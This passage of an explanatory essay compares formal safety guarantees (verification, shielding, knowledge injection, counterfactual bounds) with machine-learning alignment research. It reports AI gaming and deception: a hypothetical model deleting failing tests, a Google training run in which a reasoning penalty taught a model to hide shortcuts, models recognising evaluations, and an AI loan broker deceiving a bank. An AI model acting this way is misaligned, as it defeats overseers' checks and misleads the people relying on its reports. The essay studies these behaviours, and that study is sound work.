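The experiments used ε = 0.09 and m = 512. With the true environment, these values would give a 99.95% chance that the estimate is good enough. With a learned model, that chance drops to about 75%. When the estimate is good enough, an action that passes the 99% test has at least a 90% chance of being followed by 30 safe steps.

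The bound for learned models also requires that, in every state, the world model's probability for any event at the next step be wrong by at most ε/30, or 0.3 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call a condition of this kind "quite strong" and think it may be needed only in states that matter for safety. They chose DreamerV3 because its training reduces this error, but they didn't show that the error became small enough in the games. The shield also depends on an expert to label each state correctly, because a rule about red lights doesn't work if a red light isn't labelled.

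Their later work makes the guarantee depend more explicitly on what is known about the environment. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the total risk instead of allowing a 10% risk at every check. With a limit of 5% over 100 steps, for example, each step could add 0.05%. The new shield allows an action if the backup policy could still keep the agent safe afterwards. It also handles rules about the order of events, such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

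In small environments, where a program can list every state, this shield comes in three versions:

- If the probabilities of moving between states are known in advance, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- If the agent estimates them by counting, the guarantee holds with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough, including the dangerous ones. Doubling the look-ahead quadruples the number of tries the theorem asks for.
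- If the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee applies once learning has converged.

For environments with too many states to list, Goodall and Belardinelli again use DreamerV3, and the guarantee again requires an accurate world model. Over five runs of Seaquest, the new shield scored higher than the 2023 one and kept the rate of violations low. After three years of work, the shields are better and the conditions for their guarantees are much clearer, but there is still no proof that a large learned world model meets those conditions.

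### Putting human knowledge into a network

In 2023 Russo and Toni, in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, gave experts a way to change the network itself, whereas a shield leaves the network behind the task policy unchanged. They built on an existing design called CASTLE, which learns to predict each variable in a table of data from all the others. Their program uses the weights on the network's input connections to measure how strongly each input feeds each prediction. For example, if age feeds the prediction of income more strongly than income feeds the prediction of age, and the link is above a chosen threshold, the program draws an arrow from age to income. The result is a causal graph, a diagram of what the network treats as causing what.

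An expert looks at the graph and deletes any arrow that makes no sense. The program sets the corresponding weights to zero, trains the network again and shows the expert the new graph. This repeats until the expert has no more objections.

Russo and Toni tried this on census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The first graph contained arrows from income to age and sex, which income cannot change. They deleted those arrows, using common-sense assumptions in place of a panel of experts. They measured accuracy by the probability that the network ranks a random high earner above a random lower earner, so guessing would score 0.5. With 20,000 records, the original network scored 0.76 and the corrected one 0.86, while the number of links in the graph fell from 210 to 30.

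The improvement came from automatic pruning, not from the human corrections. Before anyone deleted an arrow, the program had already chosen a threshold and dropped the weak links, and that version, with 46 links, also scored 0.86. When Russo and Toni gave the network only their common-sense constraints, without this pruning, it scored 0.77. The corrections were still useful because they made the network more sensible without reducing its accuracy.

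Pruning can also make predictions less accurate. On Californian house prices, it cut the average squared error from 7.05 to 2.94 with 100 records but raised it from 0.66 to 1.02 with 20,000. Russo and Toni write that performance worsened by at most 1%, which fits their credit data but not this result. On artificial data, where they knew the true graph, giving the program a fifth of the graph's links helped it find others when data was scarce but made no significant difference with larger samples.

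The network is guaranteed to use only the direct links in the approved graph. If an expert deletes the arrow from sex to income, the network cannot use the "sex" column to predict income. It can still use the "relationship" column, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the prediction may depend on sex anyway. The guarantee does not ensure that the graph is correct, so any mistake the expert makes about what causes what will be built into the network.

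Russo has since worked on producing better starting graphs. In *Argumentative Causal Discovery*, Russo, Rapberger and Toni (2024) used computational argumentation, one of the centre's main symbolic methods, to learn a causal graph from data. A follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), adds language models to the argumentation.

### What would have happened otherwise?

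Jessica Lally's work at King's shows how much a causal guarantee can depend on assumptions that data can't check. Suppose half of all patients recover on drug A and half on drug B, and a particular patient took A and did not recover. B would certainly have failed too if the same people recover on either drug, but it would certainly have worked if it helps exactly the people A doesn't. Both causal models fit the data perfectly, so from the data alone we can conclude only that the probability that B would have worked is somewhere between 0 and 1.

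Many methods avoid this problem by picking one causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate the lowest and highest probabilities across every model that fits the data and their assumptions. An earlier method for calculating these bounds had to consider every possible rule for how states and actions determine the next state, and a process with only 10 states and two actions has 10²⁰ such rules. Lally and colleagues found direct formulas for the bounds, which made their method 4 to 251 times faster than a popular method that assumes a single model. They then choose the actions with the best worst-case result.

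They had to add two assumptions to get useful bounds. One is that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen cannot become more likely in the imagined alternative. In the drug example, this means the chance that B would have worked is at most 50%, and the other assumption narrows the range further. Both assumptions are plausible, but no trial could confirm them, because nobody can observe the same patient on both drugs at the same moment.

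### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What is proved | About which object | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The label stays the same for every input in a chosen range | One trained network, near one input | The verifier is correct, rounding doesn't matter, and real disturbances stay within the range |
| Shielding (2023 version) | An approved action has at least a 90% chance of being followed by 30 safe steps | A learning agent together with its environment | The world model is accurate, there are enough simulations, and the labels are right |
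| Knowledge injection | Predictions make no direct use of links an expert has deleted | The network's input connections | None for the deletion itself; the expert must be right for the graph to be causal |

Verification gives the firmest guarantee about what a network does, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of inputs and needs more computation as networks grow. Shielding comes closest to guaranteeing what a user cares about, that the whole system stays safe, but in large environments its guarantee depends on a second network that nobody has verified. Verifying that network would be hard, because someone would first have to specify what an accurate prediction is in every state.

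Knowledge injection does not have this difficulty with size, because setting a weight to zero is as easy in a large network as in a small one. It is limited by the kind of data, because an expert can say whether age causes income but not whether one pixel in a photograph causes another.

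## How does this differ from alignment research centred on machine learning?

Machine-learning-centred alignment research tries to make trained models behave as intended through training, testing and study of their internals. Many of its differences from the centre's work arise because it deals mostly with general-purpose models, such as the large language models Claude and Gemini. The submarine in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments had to play a game while obeying a formula. A large language model has no such single task. One person asks it to draft a contract and the next to repair some software, and nobody has a formula that covers both.

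| | Work typical of the centre | Machine-learning-centred alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | An agent or network with a stated task | A general-purpose language model |
| Meaning of "safe" | The system meets a specification | The system has the aims its developers intended |
| Evidence | Proof about an explicit model | Tests, monitoring and study of the model's internals |
| Main weakness | Proofs are hard to scale, and specifications hard to write | Passing every test still leaves room for hidden problems |

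These differences are only tendencies. Some of the centre's students work on interpretability, and AI companies have begun to use formal proof on a large scale.

### Specifications and aims

Under the centre's definition, a safe system comes with some assurance that its behaviour is correct, so someone first has to specify what correct behaviour is. Alignment researchers worry about specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach".

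Suppose a company asks a model to change a program until it passes all its tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail. The formula "no test fails" is now true. A verification researcher would call the specification incomplete and add a requirement that the tests stay unchanged. An alignment researcher would agree, but would also want to know why the model deleted the tests. A model trying to produce working software wouldn't have needed the extra requirement. If this model was only trying to satisfy the check, it will probably find another gap in the specification.

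The best reason to care about aims as well as specifications is that a general-purpose model will meet situations nobody listed in advance, and what it does there depends on what training has disposed it to do. But researchers cannot observe an aim directly. They have to infer it from behaviour or from the network's internal activity, and different aims can produce the same good behaviour.

### How much can tests establish?

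Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a safety argument built on this kind of evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about is expected to do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how these models were trained, and the results of its alignment tests. Each of these grounds alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

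Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they are fairly independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, then sees three reassuring results, each three times as likely from a sound model as from a misaligned one. If the results are independent, the chance of misalignment falls below 1%. If all three would fail together, for instance because the model can tell when it is being tested, they count as one result and the chance only falls to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

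The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

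METR's reason for reassurance will eventually stop applying. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the argument, and reassurance would have to depend on the tests, which METR doesn't think can justify it.

Training can also make it harder to detect cheating. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the features of solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them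 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and produced no production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty very probably taught the model to keep quiet about shortcuts, and Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

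In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a similar problem with published alignment scores, because it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or taught it to game the benchmark. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

The case for this research is that it applies to the most capable existing systems, while proof doesn't yet. Its practitioners can also point to results. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. Google learned the effect of its penalty by measuring a real training run.

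Proving a property for every input in a range has a clear advantage over testing, because a model can't pass by behaving well only on the inputs it recognises as tests. But the students' verifiers prove properties such as "the label stays the same", and nobody knows how to write "the model is not deceiving its user" as a condition on the numbers inside a network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Among proposals for very capable AI, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is the closest to the centre's view. They call for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, checkable by anyone, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

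Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir and measures the water level once an hour. The specification is that the level never goes above 10 metres. The world model states that the level rises by at most half a metre an hour with the gate shut and falls with the gate open. Suppose also that a verifier proves that the system opens the gate whenever it measures 9 metres or more, and shuts it only at a measurement below 9. Since the gate is shut only when the level is below 9 metres, the water can reach at most 9.5 before the next measurement. The specification therefore holds however the system makes its other decisions, even if it is a large neural network.

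Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of options for each component, so people don't have to write every part by hand. Machine learning can help to build the world model, for example. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield has two of the three parts, a learned world model and a written formula. It has no verifier to supply a proof, and instead estimates the risk from simulations.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He stresses the gap between model and world, which also limited the proof about the bank's loans, and thinks that no adequate model is available for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that an AI system will never help to make a dangerous pathogen would require predicting what new biological material does inside a human body. The reservoir has a milder version of the problem, because a storm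 that raises the water by 1.5 metres in an hour can push the level past 10 metres even if the proof is correct.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. The specification is obvious for the reservoir, but not for an assistant that handles a minister's correspondence. The assistant should not mislead anyone, leak secrets or offend an ally, but what counts as doing so depends on context. A list of forbidden words would block harmless letters and let harmful ones through.

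Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that an incomplete model can be useful as long as it is cautious. To run the reservoir, engineers only need to set a limit that rainfall will not exceed, not predict how much will fall on a given day, and they can raise the limit if they are unsure of it. The drawback is that the system opens the gate more often than it needs to.

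I find no way to stretch this reply over the minister's assistant.

The reply works where harm can be measured physically and engineers can agree on a safe margin, as with water levels, voltages or the distance between aircraft, but there is no comparable scale for being misled.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build the tools through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme currently aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems", which fits Ammann's reply well. Its theory teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. They want models that "soundly over approximate" their subject, meaning that the models allow for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. VeriNet's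 straight lines over-approximate a neural network in the same way.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 are active and seven have closed. None has a team lead at King's or Imperial. ARIA names only the leads, so one of the centre's supervisors could still belong to a team, but the visible connection between the centre and these projects is that they share ideas.

### Defining deception and goals

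Some of the centre's students have tried to define exactly the concepts that worry alignment researchers. Francis Rhys Ward did this for deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), with Belardinelli and Toni from the centre and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects, and what each participant gains.

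Suppose an AI broker sends loan applications to the bank. It earns 10 points when the bank approves a loan and loses 1 for a false report. An applicant has a recent default, and the broker reports a clean record. Under the definition, the broker deceives the bank if three things are true:

- The bank believes something false. Ward and colleagues read belief from behaviour: the bank approves the loan, as it would if it had seen a clean record, and it would have refused if it had seen the default.
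- The broker does not believe it. This covers a broker that knows about the default and also one that reports "clean" for everybody without regard to the record.
- The broker causes the belief intentionally. The false report earns 9 points and an honest one earns none. If the bank were certain to approve anyway, honesty would earn 10, so the broker's reason for the false report was its effect on the bank.

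A broker that read a corrupted file and passed on the error would not meet the second condition, so it would be making a mistake without deceiving anyone. The diagram also helps show where deception can arise. One arrow runs from the report to the bank's decision, and another runs from that decision to the broker's points. If the bank paid a flat fee, the second arrow would disappear and the broker would lose its reason to deceive.

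Ward and colleagues applied this to language models whose goal was to have their answers evaluated as truthful. Such a goal rewards honesty only while the evaluator can recognise a falsehood. They showed in experiments that their results about the diagrams can help reduce deception, both in language models and in agents that learn by trial and error. The definition can be used on large models because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's internals. For the same reason, it shares a weakness of testing, since a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can also mislead the researcher about its beliefs.

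Matt MacDermott, another of the centre's students, worked on how to tell whether a system has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), he, James Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with a charger at one end, chosen by coin toss. If the robot always goes to the charger, assuming that its goal is to reach the charger improves the prediction by one bit per trip, the amount of information in a coin toss. If it gets there nine times in ten, the improvement is about 0.53 bits, and if it gets there half the time, there is none. The experiments were small, and a high score doesn't show whether the goal is good. But the measure gives researchers a way to test claims about a system's goals that they would otherwise have to argue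 over.

Students have also moved into testing. In 2025, STAI CDT announced that Richard Willis would become a postdoctoral researcher on a project evaluating cooperative behaviour, funded by the UK AI Security Institute. The government had launched the institute, under an earlier name, around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Students, supervisors and directors of the centre published their thoughts on the summit's aims and outcomes that month. Mackenzie Jorgensen, then a student, later co-authored a paper on "frontier AI" and power, subtitled "Who benefits, who decides?"

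### Language models that write proofs

The two approaches meet most directly in a project that Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

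The specifications came from existing tests. Programmers often check a library by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The project turned these tests into formal statements that no input makes the program crash, and Claude then had to prove them. The results cover 239 test entry points and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

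Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. No person could read them all, but a proof assistant called Rocq checks every step, so users don't have to read the proofs or trust Claude. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET.

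This weakens a standard objection to the centre's approach, that proofs take too much expert labour. It does less to make specifications easier to write. Everyone wants programs not to crash, and programmers' tests already checked for this, but no existing set of tests defines honesty.

The project also verified the software, not the aims of the model that wrote the proofs. Rocq would correctly accept a valid proof from a model that was trying to deceive its developers, because the library would be just as safe from crashing. To find out whether Claude is trying to deceive anyone, Anthropic still depends on the kinds of tests and monitoring that METR found inadequate.
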